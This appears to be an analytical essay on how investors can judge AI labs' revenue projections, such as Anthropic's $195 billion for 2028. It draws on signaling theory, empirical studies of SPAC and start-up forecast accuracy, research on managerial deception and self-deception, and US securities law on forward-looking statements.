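In Spence's example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker won't get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive worker will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5,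 for example, the education needed for a raise of 1 costs the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75. The employer can therefore use education to tell them apart, even though it doesn't make either of them more productive.

A figure on a slide fails Spence's condition because a weak lab can write "$200 billion" as easily as a strong one. A compute commitment may meet the condition, since the contract is less risky for a lab that expects its sales to pay for the computing. But if a weak lab would go bankrupt anyway, its suppliers and lenders would bear much of the loss on the contract. Signing might then cost the lab's owners very little, and investors would learn less from it.

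Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, applied the idea to founders who sell part of a company. Most people would rather spread their wealth over many investments than keep it in a single risky one. A founder who keeps a large stake is giving up that safety, and she is more willing to do so if she knows that the project is good. Investors who see the stake can work out what she knows. In Leland and Pyle's main example, the company's value is

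value = K + m × [−ln(1 − s) − s]

where K is what the project costs, s is the share the founder keeps, and m is larger when the project is riskier or the founder dislikes risk more. Let K and m both be 100. If the founder keeps 20%, investors value the company at 102. If she keeps 50% they value it at 119, and if she keeps 80% they value it at 181. The signal is expensive for her, because she has to hold more of the company than she would want to if investors simply believed her.

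The formula also suggests why a founder's stake may be weaker evidence at a very large lab. Each of Anthropic's co-founders planned to take about $250 million out of the listing, and a founder with that much cash can tolerate more risk on her remaining shares than one whose whole wealth is in the company. Her m is therefore smaller, and the same stake is weaker evidence of what she knows. She may also keep her shares for their votes. Even if her stake does reflect confidence, it is confidence in the company's overall value, which doesn't show that she believes a particular revenue figure for 2028.

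### Facts that investors can check

Other models suppose that the speaker can stay silent but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever she is shown. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, this line of work began with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found that when a salesman withholds information about his product, buyers expect that information to be unfavourable.

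Suppose five labs have current sales of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove its figure with audited accounts. If none of them publishes, investors assume each has the average, 60. The labs with 80 and 100 therefore do better by publishing. Investors then know that the silent labs average 40, so the lab with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the lab with 40 publishes as well. Only the lab with 20 has nothing to gain from publishing, and investors can infer its sales from its silence.

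A lab stays silent about its sales only if they are no higher than the figure investors assume for silent labs. But that figure has to be the average for the labs that stay silent. Unless those labs all have the same sales, some of them are above the average and would rather publish their sales.

An auditor can check a lab's current revenue against its contracts, invoices and bank statements. A forecast for 2030 has no such records, because the sales haven't happened yet and some of the products don't exist. Even an honest lab therefore can't prove the figure to an investor.

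Records that already exist can show whether the lab's managers believe the forecast. A lab can show investors the budget its board approved, or the assumptions about prices and customer numbers behind the 2030 figure. It can also say whether the figure is a base case or a best case. By Milgrom's reasoning, an investor who asks for the budget and doesn't get it should suspect that it contains a lower number.

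That inference is weaker in practice, because labs have other reasons for silence. A competitor could learn a lot about planned prices and products from a budget, and a lawyer may advise against sharing it. When OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate, Milgrom's argument, applied strictly, would have implied that it used the most flattering method, but the company may simply not want to discuss its accounts. The argument also holds only if investors punish silence. If more people want to invest in a round than the lab has room for, an investor who insists on seeing the budget may lose her place to one who doesn't ask.

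### Three restraints on a forecaster

Nobody can check a long-range forecast before the investor has to decide, so the investor has to consider what the forecaster could lose by exaggerating. The forecaster could face a legal penalty, damage to their reputation, or losses on their own stake.

A legal penalty is the most direct of these, but it can be weaker when investors expect exaggeration. Smith points out that an investor who sues has to show that she acted on the false statement and lost money because of it. If she knew that labs inflate their forecasts by 30% and corrected for it, the exaggeration didn't change what she did, so she has no claim. Many companies also insure their managers against lawsuits, so the managers pay less of the penalty themselves.

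Reputation matters most to people who expect to deal with the same audience again. Spence opens his paper by telling readers that they have more reason to trust his description of it if they think he will write others. The job applicants in his model look for work too rarely to build that kind of reputation, so they need certificates, but AI labs raise money often enough to build one.

Reputation restrains a lab more when investors can catch an exaggerated forecast sooner. Suppose exaggerating is worth $5 billion to a lab now but will cost it $8 billion in later funding once investors catch it. If the lab discounts the future at 30% a year, a loss one year away counts as $6.2 billion today, so the lab is better off being honest. If the loss is four years away, it counts as only $2.8 billion, and the lab gains by exaggerating. Investors may also be unable to tell exaggeration from bad luck.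 If they blame the lab for only half of its misses, the expected one-year loss falls to $3.1 billion, which is too little to deter it.

A lab's reputation also stops being a good reason to believe its forecasts when the lab is close to the last funding round it will need. A lab that planned to exaggerate only once would do best to forecast accurately for years, then use the trust it had earned in its largest sale of shares. An investor can't rule this out from the lab's record, because an honest lab would have the same record.

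People who make a forecast are less likely to inflate it if they own a stake in the company and can't sell before the truth comes out. Anthropic's founders have far more to lose from a missed forecast than to gain from an inflated one, so they have a strong reason not to show investors a figure they don't believe. Their stake doesn't correct a figure they believe that is too high, because a founder who is wrong about 2030 has the same reasons to keep her shares as one who is right.

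## How do forecasts made to raise money turn out at other companies?

Nobody can check Anthropic's 2028 projection for another two years, but researchers have checked many forecasts that other companies made when they needed money. The closest cases are American companies that went public by merging with a *special purpose acquisition company*, or SPAC.

A SPAC is a company with no business of its own that sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and then has 18 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with. Its shareholders vote on the merger, and any of them can ask for the $10 back. The private company therefore has to persuade them to leave their money in, and so do the SPAC's founders, called sponsors, who typically hold a 20% stake that pays off only if a merger happens. Companies merging with SPACs were also freer to publish projections than companies selling shares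 in the ordinary way, because most of them believed that American law protected those projections from lawsuits.

### Revenue projections in SPAC mergers

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers two decades of SPAC mergers. In 80% of them, the company published at least one financial projection, and the average projection looked nearly four years ahead. Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that had come due. The paper's online appendix breaks the results down by how far ahead the forecasts looked.

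| Forecast horizon | Forecasts checked | Met or beaten | Average shortfall, as a share of assets | Median shortfall, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 102 | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| Two years | 39 | 21% | 22% | 6% |
| Three years | 10 | 10% | 88% | 29% |
| Four years | 1 | 0% | 175% | 175% |

Accuracy falls quickly as forecasts extend further into the future, but the researchers could check only eleven forecasts for more than two years ahead, because most of the mergers were recent. Eleven forecasts are weak evidence about how accurate a forecast for 2030 will be.

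Most companies didn't miss their revenue forecasts by much. The median result was 4% below forecast, and the average was 14% below because 16% of results fell short by more than half. The worst misses came mainly from the companies that had forecast the fastest growth. Among the quarter of companies with the lowest projected growth, 47% of results met the forecast and the median shortfall was 1%. Among the quarter with the highest, 18% met it, the median shortfall was 20%, and two in five fell short by more than half.

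To include mergers too recent to have results, Blankespoor and colleagues compared the projected growth rates with what other newly listed companies had achieved. The SPAC companies projected average growth of 116% a year, while companies that had listed in the ordinary way had grown by 41%. Average growth at the ordinary companies also slowed from 60% in the first year to 28% in the fifth, since it is harder to double a large business than a small one. The average SPAC projection fell only from 123% for the first year to 116% for the fifth. That comparison overstates the problem a little, because only the more ambitious companies projected five years ahead.

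Companies with no sales yet made the most extravagant forecasts. The 33 that forecast fifth-year revenue expected an average of about $2.1 billion. Ordinary listed companies that had also started with no revenue averaged $43 million in revenue by then, and half of them had $1 million or less.

A small group of space companies shows the same pattern. SpaceNews checked the results of those that had presented projections to SPAC investors in 2021. Rocket Lab beat its 2022 revenue target, Planet met its target, and Terran Orbital came within 2%, while the others missed badly. All of them were on course to miss their 2023 targets. Rocket Lab had forecast $267 million for 2023. By that autumn, it needed $83 million in the fourth quarter to reach that figure, but it expected about $67 million in the third.

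PitchBook's *SPACs at VC's Gate* (2026) calls such projections "speculative, nearly to the point of being worthless". That seems too harsh for the one-year forecasts, since the typical company came close to its forecast. It better describes what fast-growing companies projected for later years.

Most of the companies stopped forecasting once they had the money. Only 38% gave any guidance in the year after the merger, and those that did looked about seven months ahead on average. Their earlier projections had reached about six times as far, and their businesses hadn't become that much harder to predict. They had published long projections because the deal called for them, so they chose the projections at least partly for their effect, though this doesn't show whether they believed the figures.

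### Who bought on the projections

*Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and George, 2021), an early study of 142 deals, found that share prices rose more when a company projected faster growth, and that small investors did the extra buying. The published version, *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023), covers 373 deals announced between 2010 and mid-2022. The table divides the completed mergers into four equal groups by projected growth.

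| Projected growth | Average projection, per year | Forecast above actual first-year revenue, average | Shares against similar companies after a year | Companies that faced a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8% | 26% | −19% | 9% |
| Second quarter | 24% | 25% | −53% | 8% |
| Third quarter | 57% | 44% | −55% | 21% |
| Highest quarter | 197% | 387% | −61% | 28% |

The 387% is an average, so a few extreme misses can dominate it. Dambra and colleagues divide the error by actual revenue, which means a company that forecast $50 million and sold $1 million counts as 4,900% too high. Across the whole sample, the median forecast was only 5% above the result, which agrees well with what Blankespoor and colleagues found.

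In the five days around the announcement, shares in the highest-growth quarter of companies rose 7.8% more than the market, compared with 1.4% for the lowest. Small investors' purchases exceeded their sales by 12% of their trading in the highest quarter and by under 2% in the lowest. Trades above $50,000, which mostly come from institutions, showed no such pattern. Twitter users also mentioned the highest-growth companies three times as often.

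Kimball Chapman, Richard Frankel and Xiumin Martin concluded nearly the opposite in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SPACs and Forward-Looking Disclosure*, finding that forecasts didn't mislead small investors on average. They read the investor presentations of 236 SPACs from 2015 to 2020, of which 220 contained a forecast. Companies that published more forecasts attracted less buying from small investors and more from institutions, and their share prices didn't fall back afterwards.

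Both results can be right, because Chapman, Frankel and Martin counted how many forecasts a company gave, whereas Dambra and colleagues looked at how much growth it promised. A professional investor can check far more when a company sets out its expected sales, margins, investment and profit than when it shows one steep revenue line. For judging a single very high target, the amount of growth forecast seems more relevant than the number of figures given with it.

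Even so, the high forecasts may not have caused the trouble that followed. The quarter of companies with the highest forecasts were young and had hardly any sales, and Dambra and colleagues found that projected growth predicted missed forecasts less well once they took past revenue into account. Perhaps investors would have bought shares in a young electric-car company whatever revenue it forecast.

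In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026), Yuchi Yao tries to weigh the benefits of projections against the harm. In his model, skilled investors test the assumptions behind a projection and less skilled ones take it too literally. Among 6,592 large private companies, he estimates that 115 weak ones completed a merger only because the projections attracted less skilled investors, who lost about $50 million per deal. These figures come from a simulation, but they show how the same projection can inform some investors and mislead others. The buyers in the labs' private funding rounds were mostly professional investors, who in the SPAC studies weren't moved much by high growth figures. Since Anthropic's listing, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares based on such figures.

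### Forecasts by start-ups

SPACs attracted some unusually speculative companies, but start-ups that raised money from venture capital funds were also too optimistic. *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* compares such start-ups' forecasts with their results up to five years later. According to IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, the forecasts overstated profit by an average of 35% one year ahead, 67% three years ahead and 122% five years ahead.

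The revenue forecasts behind those profits were slightly too low for the next year and far too high for the fifth. That pattern would suit a company that wanted both a high valuation and a good first year. Venture capitalists told Dambra and colleagues that they saw the same pattern in SPAC projections, where the forecasts for the early years tended to be cautious.

The bias was also much larger in businesses that outsiders find hard to value. Biotechnology companies forecast 49% too much revenue for the next year and 305% too much for the fifth. Retailers forecast 41% too little for the next year and only 3% too much for the fifth. Armstrong and his co-authors think managers exaggerated strategically, since they did it most where investors were least able to catch them.

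The biotechnology figure may have a more innocent explanation. Suppose a company has a one-in-four chance of selling $400 million of a new drug in five years, and will otherwise sell nothing. On average, such a company will sell $100 million. If a hundred of them each show investors the $400 million, a researcher who later compares forecasts with sales will find the forecasts 300% too high. Each company could still have been sincere if it told investors that the figure assumed success, but the data don't record how companies presented their forecasts. Retailers rarely face all-or-nothing outcomes, which could explain why their five-year forecasts were nearly right. This wouldn't explain the low first-year forecasts, which look more deliberate.

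European start-ups that already had investors were too optimistic about revenue even one year ahead. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* describes a study by Veroniek Collewaert, Tom Vanacker and Frederik Anseel, who used yearly forecasts that companies had sent to two large venture capital investors. On average, the companies forecast 22% more revenue than they earned. An investor could correct a 22% overstatement by multiplying the forecast by 0.82, a much smaller discount than that of the investor Guy Kawasaki, who likes to say that he multiplies start-ups' projections by 0.1.

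UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game* reports that forecasts by chief executives who had founded their companies overshot results by 15%, while forecasts by hired chief executives overshot by 27%. If devotion to the company were the main source of optimism, founders should have overshot by more. The researchers think founders are more careful because they expect to deal with the same investors for longer and have more to lose by disappointing them. But founders may also know their businesses better, which would make them more accurate even if they weren't thinking about investors.

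Investors in the study wanted ambitious forecasts. One said he wanted to see growth above 50% a year: "The more ambitious they are, the more I like it." But investors rated companies as riskier when their results fell short of their forecasts, and an over-optimistic forecast didn't help a company get its next round of funding. Exaggeration seems to help less once investors have seen a year or two of results.

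### Guidance from listed companies

Listed companies call their public forecasts *guidance*, and they mostly give it for the current quarter or year. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002), Rogers and Stocken tested whether managers' motives bias these forecasts. They studied 955 forecasts of yearly earnings per share that 600 American companies issued from 1996 to 2000. They also estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts. When earnings are hard to predict, investors can't easily tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one.

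Rogers and Stocken found that when earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial trouble gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy companies, while companies in industries with a few dominant sellers gave more pessimistic forecasts. They suggest that the troubled managers wanted to keep their investors and their jobs, and that the dominant companies wanted their markets to look less attractive to newcomers. A published version of the study, which also examined lawsuits and managers' own share dealing, reached the same general conclusion that managers were more willing to bias a forecast when the market was less able to detect the bias.

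AI labs partly fit both descriptions, since they depend on outside money and a few of them dominate their market. Their revenue several years ahead is also exceptionally hard to predict, so if listed companies are any guide, the labs have unusual freedom to skew forecasts in whichever direction suits them. They probably have more reason to raise forecasts to attract capital than to lower them to deter competitors, since every large technology company already knows that the AI market is attractive.

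When a forecast contained good news and the company had predictable reasons to exaggerate, investors discounted the forecast by about the right amount, so the share price rose less. This is how investors behave in the models of expected exaggeration. But investors at first took bad news at face value, even when it was predictably biased, and prices corrected later.

However, Richard Frankel, Maureen McNichols and Peter Wilson found in 1995 that forecasts by managers who were about to raise money were unbiased. Rogers and Stocken therefore didn't test whether managers exaggerate at such times. The threat of a lawsuit is severe then, and the forecasts were for earnings that investors would soon see. SPAC companies were also raising money, but they thought they had legal protection and they forecast years ahead. So a need for money doesn't by itself make a forecast too high, but it seems to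 when the forecaster expects no penalty or a late one.

Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, asked managers what they privately expected, which none of the studies above observed. They surveyed 357 people responsible for guidance at listed American companies, mostly heads of investor relations and finance chiefs. About 60% said their own expectation for earnings was above the middle of the range they gave the public, and a further 24% said it was probably above the top. Fewer than 7% said it was below the middle.

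This survey is the best direct evidence that companies show outsiders a different number from the one they believe, usually a lower one. Of the managers surveyed, 79% said it was very important to meet their latest guidance, and a low figure is easier to meet. By the definitions used for the labs, a company that presents such a range as its honest expectation has set a figure low on purpose. Anthropic now has the same reason to be cautious about its next few quarters. However, the survey asked about near-term earnings, and only about 30% of the managers said their companies gave any guidance for two to five years ahead, so it can't show whether companies are still cautious when they forecast that far ahead.

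### Did the forecasters believe their figures?

When a manager forecasts $70 million and the company falls short, she may have lied, expecting only $40 million when she wrote the figure (deceit). She may have talked herself into expecting $70 million by the time she presented it (self-persuasion). Or she may have been an optimist all along, and investors picked her company over others because of her optimism (selection). An investor loses the same money in each case, but only deceit makes the forecast insincere.

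If investors back the companies with the highest forecasts, those forecasts can be too high on average even if founders as a group have no bias. Suppose a hundred start-ups are each heading for $50 million of revenue. Their founders make honest estimates that average $50 million but are typically off by $15 million. If a fund backs the ten with the highest estimates, those ten will have forecast about $76 million on average, roughly 50% more than they go on to earn.

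The survey of guidance is the clearest test for deceit because it compares managers' public figures with their private ones. It shows that managers are quite willing to let the two differ. The start-ups' forecasts were low for the first year and high for the fifth, which also suggests calculation. A founder who had fooled herself, or whom a fund had chosen for her optimism, should have been too optimistic about the first year as well.

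Rogers and Stocken found that managers exaggerated more when they had more to gain and when the truth was harder to pin down. This pattern could reflect either lying or wishful thinking, since people find it easier to believe what suits them when the evidence is unclear. A struggling manager with unpredictable earnings can more easily lie, but can also more easily believe an optimistic forecast.

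*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether people come to believe claims they will have to sell to others. Participants took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people that they had done well, while a control group learned nothing about this. Before any persuasion began, each participant privately estimated her chance of being among the two best in her group.

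The researchers paid for those estimates in a way that rewarded honesty. Each participant named the lottery odds at which she would be equally happy to enter the lottery or to win the same prize only if her score was in the top two. If she overstated her chance, she would end up betting on her own score when the lottery offered better odds. Nobody she would later need to impress saw her answer.

*Deception and Self-Deception* reports that people who expected to persuade others were even more overconfident than those who didn't, by 50% according to an early version of the paper (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2016). They also took less notice of objective feedback about their scores. The feedback was partly random, so the researchers could compare people who had become more confident by chance with people who hadn't. The more confident people were more convincing face to face.

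Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found much the same in another experiment, and saw part of how it happens. When participants could gather information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others looked for it in ways likely to bring good news. A lab executive preparing for investors makes similar choices, such as which customers to call or which month's growth to extrapolate.

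Participants in both experiments judged something that had already happened, and they had only a short time to persuade themselves. An executive may pitch the same forecast for months, which could strengthen the effect, but she also has a finance team that can contradict her. The experiments show that wanting to persuade others can change what people privately believe, but they didn't measure how much this raises a revenue forecast.

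Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) give better evidence on the size of forecast errors in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*. Over five years they asked more than 6,000 American businesses, most of them very small, to predict their card and online sales for the next three months, and checked the answers against payment records. The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and only 18% landed within 10% of the result. The owners had no investor to impress, and they earned a bonus, usually $25, if they were accurate.

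The researchers raised the bonus to as much as $400 for some randomly chosen owners. At $400, average optimism fell by about three quarters. The owners evidently could make a more sober estimate, and did so when enough money depended on it. This doesn't fit plain deceit, since they had nobody to deceive, or firm belief, since $400 wouldn't change a firm belief. A lot of business optimism may be sincere even though people wouldn't bet on it. The improvement didn't last into later rounds of the survey, and individual forecasts remained poor because the bonus did little to correct each owner's particular errors.

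The people in charge of finance at large companies are also badly overconfident, in the sense that the ranges they forecast are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. According to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, the typical range was 14.5% wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2%.

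The executives had nothing to gain by misleading researchers about the stock market, so deceit is a poor explanation for their narrow ranges. Those who gave the narrowest ranges for the market were also too sure about their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* found that finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but not by enough. Almost 90% of the managers in the guidance survey were at least 70% confident that earnings would land inside their first published range, but at their own companies earnings had done so 31% of the time.

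A finance chief's forecasts can be right on average even if the ranges around them are far too narrow. Anthropic's reported projection for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, is only about 5% wide, which would be much too precise if it were meant to cover what might happen in two years. The reporters' sources may have meant it as a rounded central estimate, in which case the range of plausible outcomes is much wider and nobody has published it.

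The evidence on selection is the weakest, because a researcher would need the forecasts of companies that didn't get money as well as those that did. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, had French government data on both kinds of company, but not their forecasts. They trained a statistical model to predict which new companies would succeed. Venture capitalists had backed some companies that predictably did badly and turned down others that predictably did well. The investors gave too much weight to traits that fit the image of a successful founder, such as being a man or having gone to an elite school.

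Confidence could easily be another of those traits, but Lyonnet and Stern didn't measure it. The SPAC market supports the idea more directly, since prices rose most for the companies that promised most. The evidence from European start-ups suggests a limit, because the optimists were no more likely to raise another round. Selection is therefore likely to matter most when investors first meet a company and have no results to compare with its promises.

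The SPAC studies can't separate the three explanations, because nobody recorded what those companies' managers privately expected. The other studies make a mixture most likely. The survey and the start-up forecasts suggest that managers consider a figure's effect when choosing which one to show, and the experiments suggest that presenting a figure makes them more inclined to believe it. An investor who asks only whether a manager is lying will therefore miss a good part of the exaggeration.

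### Companies that grow several-fold in a year

Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in 2025. The ordinary newly listed companies that Blankespoor and colleagues used for comparison grew by an average of 60% in the first year, with a standard deviation of 88 percentage points, so Anthropic's growth was almost twelve standard deviations above their average. No study cited here includes enough companies like Anthropic to show how their forecasts turn out.

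The SPAC companies that projected similar growth were much less established than Anthropic. Those in the highest quarter had average revenue of $4.8 million in the year before the merger, and many had never sold anything. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was almost a thousand times as large. A company with no sales has to guess whether anyone will want its product, but Anthropic can start from millions of paid uses and estimate how fast they will increase. Its projection also assumes that growth will slow sharply, to about 94% a year after 2026, while the typical SPAC projection hardly slowed.

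Ignoring those differences, one could apply the SPAC results directly. For the fastest-growing quarter of companies in Blankespoor's sample, the median result was 20% below forecast and the average was 34% below, which would turn $195 billion into $156 billion or $129 billion. These figures are probably too low for a company with so much existing revenue, and perhaps too high for a two-year forecast, since most of the misses behind them were on forecasts only one year ahead.

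Forecasts tend to be more optimistic the further ahead they look, and this pattern is more likely to apply to AI labs than any particular discount is. It appeared among both SPAC companies and American start-ups, and the reasons for it apply fully to AI labs, since distant forecasts are checked late and the evidence for them is unclear. A lab's figure for 2030 deserves much more suspicion than its figure for next year, even if the same people made both with the same sincerity.

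We also learn less about a forecaster from a wrong forecast when the company is growing very fast. If Anthropic's revenue grows by 70% a year from Goldman's $52 billion for 2026, rather than the projected 94%, it will reach $150 billion in 2028, and the projection will look 30% too high. If it grows by 120% a year, it will reach $252 billion, and the same projection will look too low. Managers who honestly expected 94% could easily be wrong by that much in either direction. The SPAC and start-up studies mostly cover slower-growing companies and include few that beat their forecasts.

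## What does the law require a forecaster to believe?

American law doesn't punish a company just because its forecast turned out wrong. If a lab told investors to expect $195 billion of revenue in 2028 and took in $150 billion, an investor who lost money would usually have to show that the managers didn't expect $195 billion when they gave the figure, or that they hid how little basis they had for it.

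### When a belief counts as a fact

Securities law mostly forbids false statements of fact, and a forecast for 2028 isn't yet true or false. But a manager who tells investors "we expect $195 billion" also makes a claim about what she expects, and that claim can be false on the day she makes it.

The Supreme Court considered this idea in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). The owner of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the small shareholders at $42 a share, and the bank's directors recommended the price as "high value". One shareholder, Doris Sandberg, sued, arguing that the directors hadn't believed this and had endorsed the price to keep their seats. According to the court archive Oyez, the jury awarded her $18 a share, the extra amount it thought she would have received under an adequate valuation.

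The Court agreed that a statement of belief can be false either because the speaker doesn't hold the belief or because the belief is wrong about its subject. It required an investor to show both. Suppose a lab's managers expect $100 billion, tell investors they expect $200 billion, and then earn $200 billion by luck. They lied about what they believed, but that alone wouldn't make them liable under this ruling. Sandberg lost on a separate point, since the owner already held 85% of the shares and didn't need the small shareholders' votes.

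The more important case for a company selling shares to the public is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for false statements in a registration statement even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

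The funds didn't claim that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. An appeals court let the funds sue anyway, holding that a wrong opinion was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a company can be liable for a pure opinion if it didn't sincerely hold that opinion, or if it left out important facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

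Justice Elena Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. Its managers may be sincere, but investors would assume somebody had checked. A revenue forecast could mislead in the same way if nobody had done more than extend last year's growth rate. A forecaster who sincerely believes an optimistic forecast can fail only this part of the test.

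A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, because investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. If four of a lab's five internal models forecast 2028 revenue near $195 billion and the fifth forecast $90 billion, the lab could probably publish the higher figure without mentioning the lower one. If all five forecast $90 billion and the lab published the higher figure on the chief executive's hunch, failing to disclose this would probably mislead investors.

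Courts have extended this reasoning to other kinds of securities claims. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors held securities that would pay out if American regulators approved a drug by a certain date. Sanofi had said it was confident of approval without revealing that the regulators had repeatedly criticized its trials. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, partly because the investors were sophisticated and knew that companies and regulators argue about trial design. A venture fund suing a lab would probably face the same argument, since it knows that forecasts for a new industry rest on disputed assumptions.

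### Private sales, vague claims and warnings

Rule 10b-5, the main securities fraud rule, applies to private labs as well as listed ones. It was issued under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers deception in the sale of "any security", whether or not it is listed on an exchange. OpenAI's funding rounds therefore fall under the same rule as sales of Anthropic's listed shares. An investor who sues under the rule must prove reliance and loss, and also that the speaker made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly.

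Private investors often sign contracts that weaken any later legal claim over a company's projections. Many American funds start from the National Venture Capital Association's model agreement, in which the company typically promises only that it prepared its projections in good faith. That is close to promising that it believes them, and it leaves the investor to judge whether they are sound.

Lawyers call a statement *puffery* when it is too vague for anyone to sue over. The website for Anthropic's share sale opened by stating a belief that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". No reasonable investor could work out a share price from that, so a court would almost certainly call it puffery. A manager who predicts "strong growth" has similar protection, but a dollar figure for a named year is specific enough for an investor to rely on.

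Warnings give a forecast more legal protection. In 1993 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over bonds that had financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it didn't. The court found that the prospectus had also warned bondholders of that risk, noting for instance that the casino had no operating history. The *bespeaks caution* doctrine, as judges call it, requires warnings that fit the particular forecast, so a general reminder that investing is risky is not enough.

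Anthropic's prospectus warned investors at length (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Length alone wouldn't sway a judge, but some of the disclosures were specific. According to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many others paid by usage and had made no further commitment, while Anthropic owed suppliers minimum payments for years. Anyone who later sued over a missed revenue forecast would have to explain why those facts hadn't alerted them to the risk.

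### The safe harbor and who is outside it

In 1995 Congress thought the fear of lawsuits was stopping listed companies from publishing forecasts, so it gave them a stronger defence. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act created a *safe harbor* that blocks private suits over a forward-looking statement in either of two main situations. The first is when the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings. The second is when the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, so even a reckless forecast is protected.

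Several federal appeals courts have read the "or" in the safe harbor literally, which lets a listed company with good enough warnings defeat a private suit even if its managers didn't believe the forecast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can still bring a case, because the safe harbor applies only to private suits.

Congress did not extend the safe harbor to initial public offerings or to companies that don't file regular reports with the SEC. The safe harbor therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's investor forecasts or anything Anthropic forecast in connection with its listing. It can cover Anthropic's later guidance, because Anthropic now files regular reports.

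Companies merging with SPACs had claimed the safe harbor for forward-looking statements for years, because a loose definition in the rules seemed to allow it. The SEC closed that gap with rules adopted in January 2024 and effective that July. The private company in such a merger now also signs the registration statement, which exposes it to liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act.

| Where the forecast appears | Main federal rule | Must an investor prove intent or recklessness? | 1995 safe harbor |
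|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | No |
| Prospectus for a first listing | Section 11 | No | No |
| Registration statement for a SPAC merger, since July 2024 | Section 11 | No | No |
| Guidance from a listed company | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, and often actual knowledge | Yes |

The 2024 rules also require SPACs and the companies they merge with to disclose why they prepared a projection, who prepared it and what it assumes. They must say whether the projection still reflects management's views and, if it doesn't, why they are showing it. No equivalent rule applies to a slide that a private lab shows to a venture fund.

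### How a forecast travels through a listing

A company may include a revenue forecast in its IPO prospectus. A 1979 SEC rule gives it some protection if it makes the forecast in good faith and with a reasonable basis, but litigation over what counts as reasonable could last for years. Almost every company leaves the forecast out, but investors still want one and usually get it another way.

Some weeks before the sale, the company holds an *analyst day* for research analysts at the banks handling the sale. Managers explain the business and usually go through their own financial model. The analysts then build separate forecasts and discuss them with large investors, mostly by phone or in person, because a written report before the sale would create legal risk. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which forbids a company from giving analysts important information that it withholds from the public, doesn't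 apply until the company is listed.

When a forecast reaches investors through an analyst, the person responsible for it also changes. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is whoever has final control over it. An analyst's forecast is normally her own statement, even if she started from the company's spreadsheet. The investor therefore gets a 2030 figure from someone who doesn't claim to report what the managers believe.

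Facebook's 2012 listing showed how this can hurt small investors. While marketing the shares, Facebook lowered the revenue guidance it had given the banks' analysts, who cut their forecasts and told large clients. People who had only the prospectus saw a vague addition about users moving to mobile phones. Massachusetts regulators fined Morgan Stanley $5 million after finding that one of its senior bankers had helped Facebook prepare its calls to the analysts. Facebook later paid $35 million to settle a shareholder suit.

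Anthropic's listing seems to have followed the usual route. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus", and the prospectus contained no revenue forecast. It did give figures for future spending. Fried reports that payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. The marketing website included a video chapter titled "Financial model", but the highlights printed on the page were third-quarter results.

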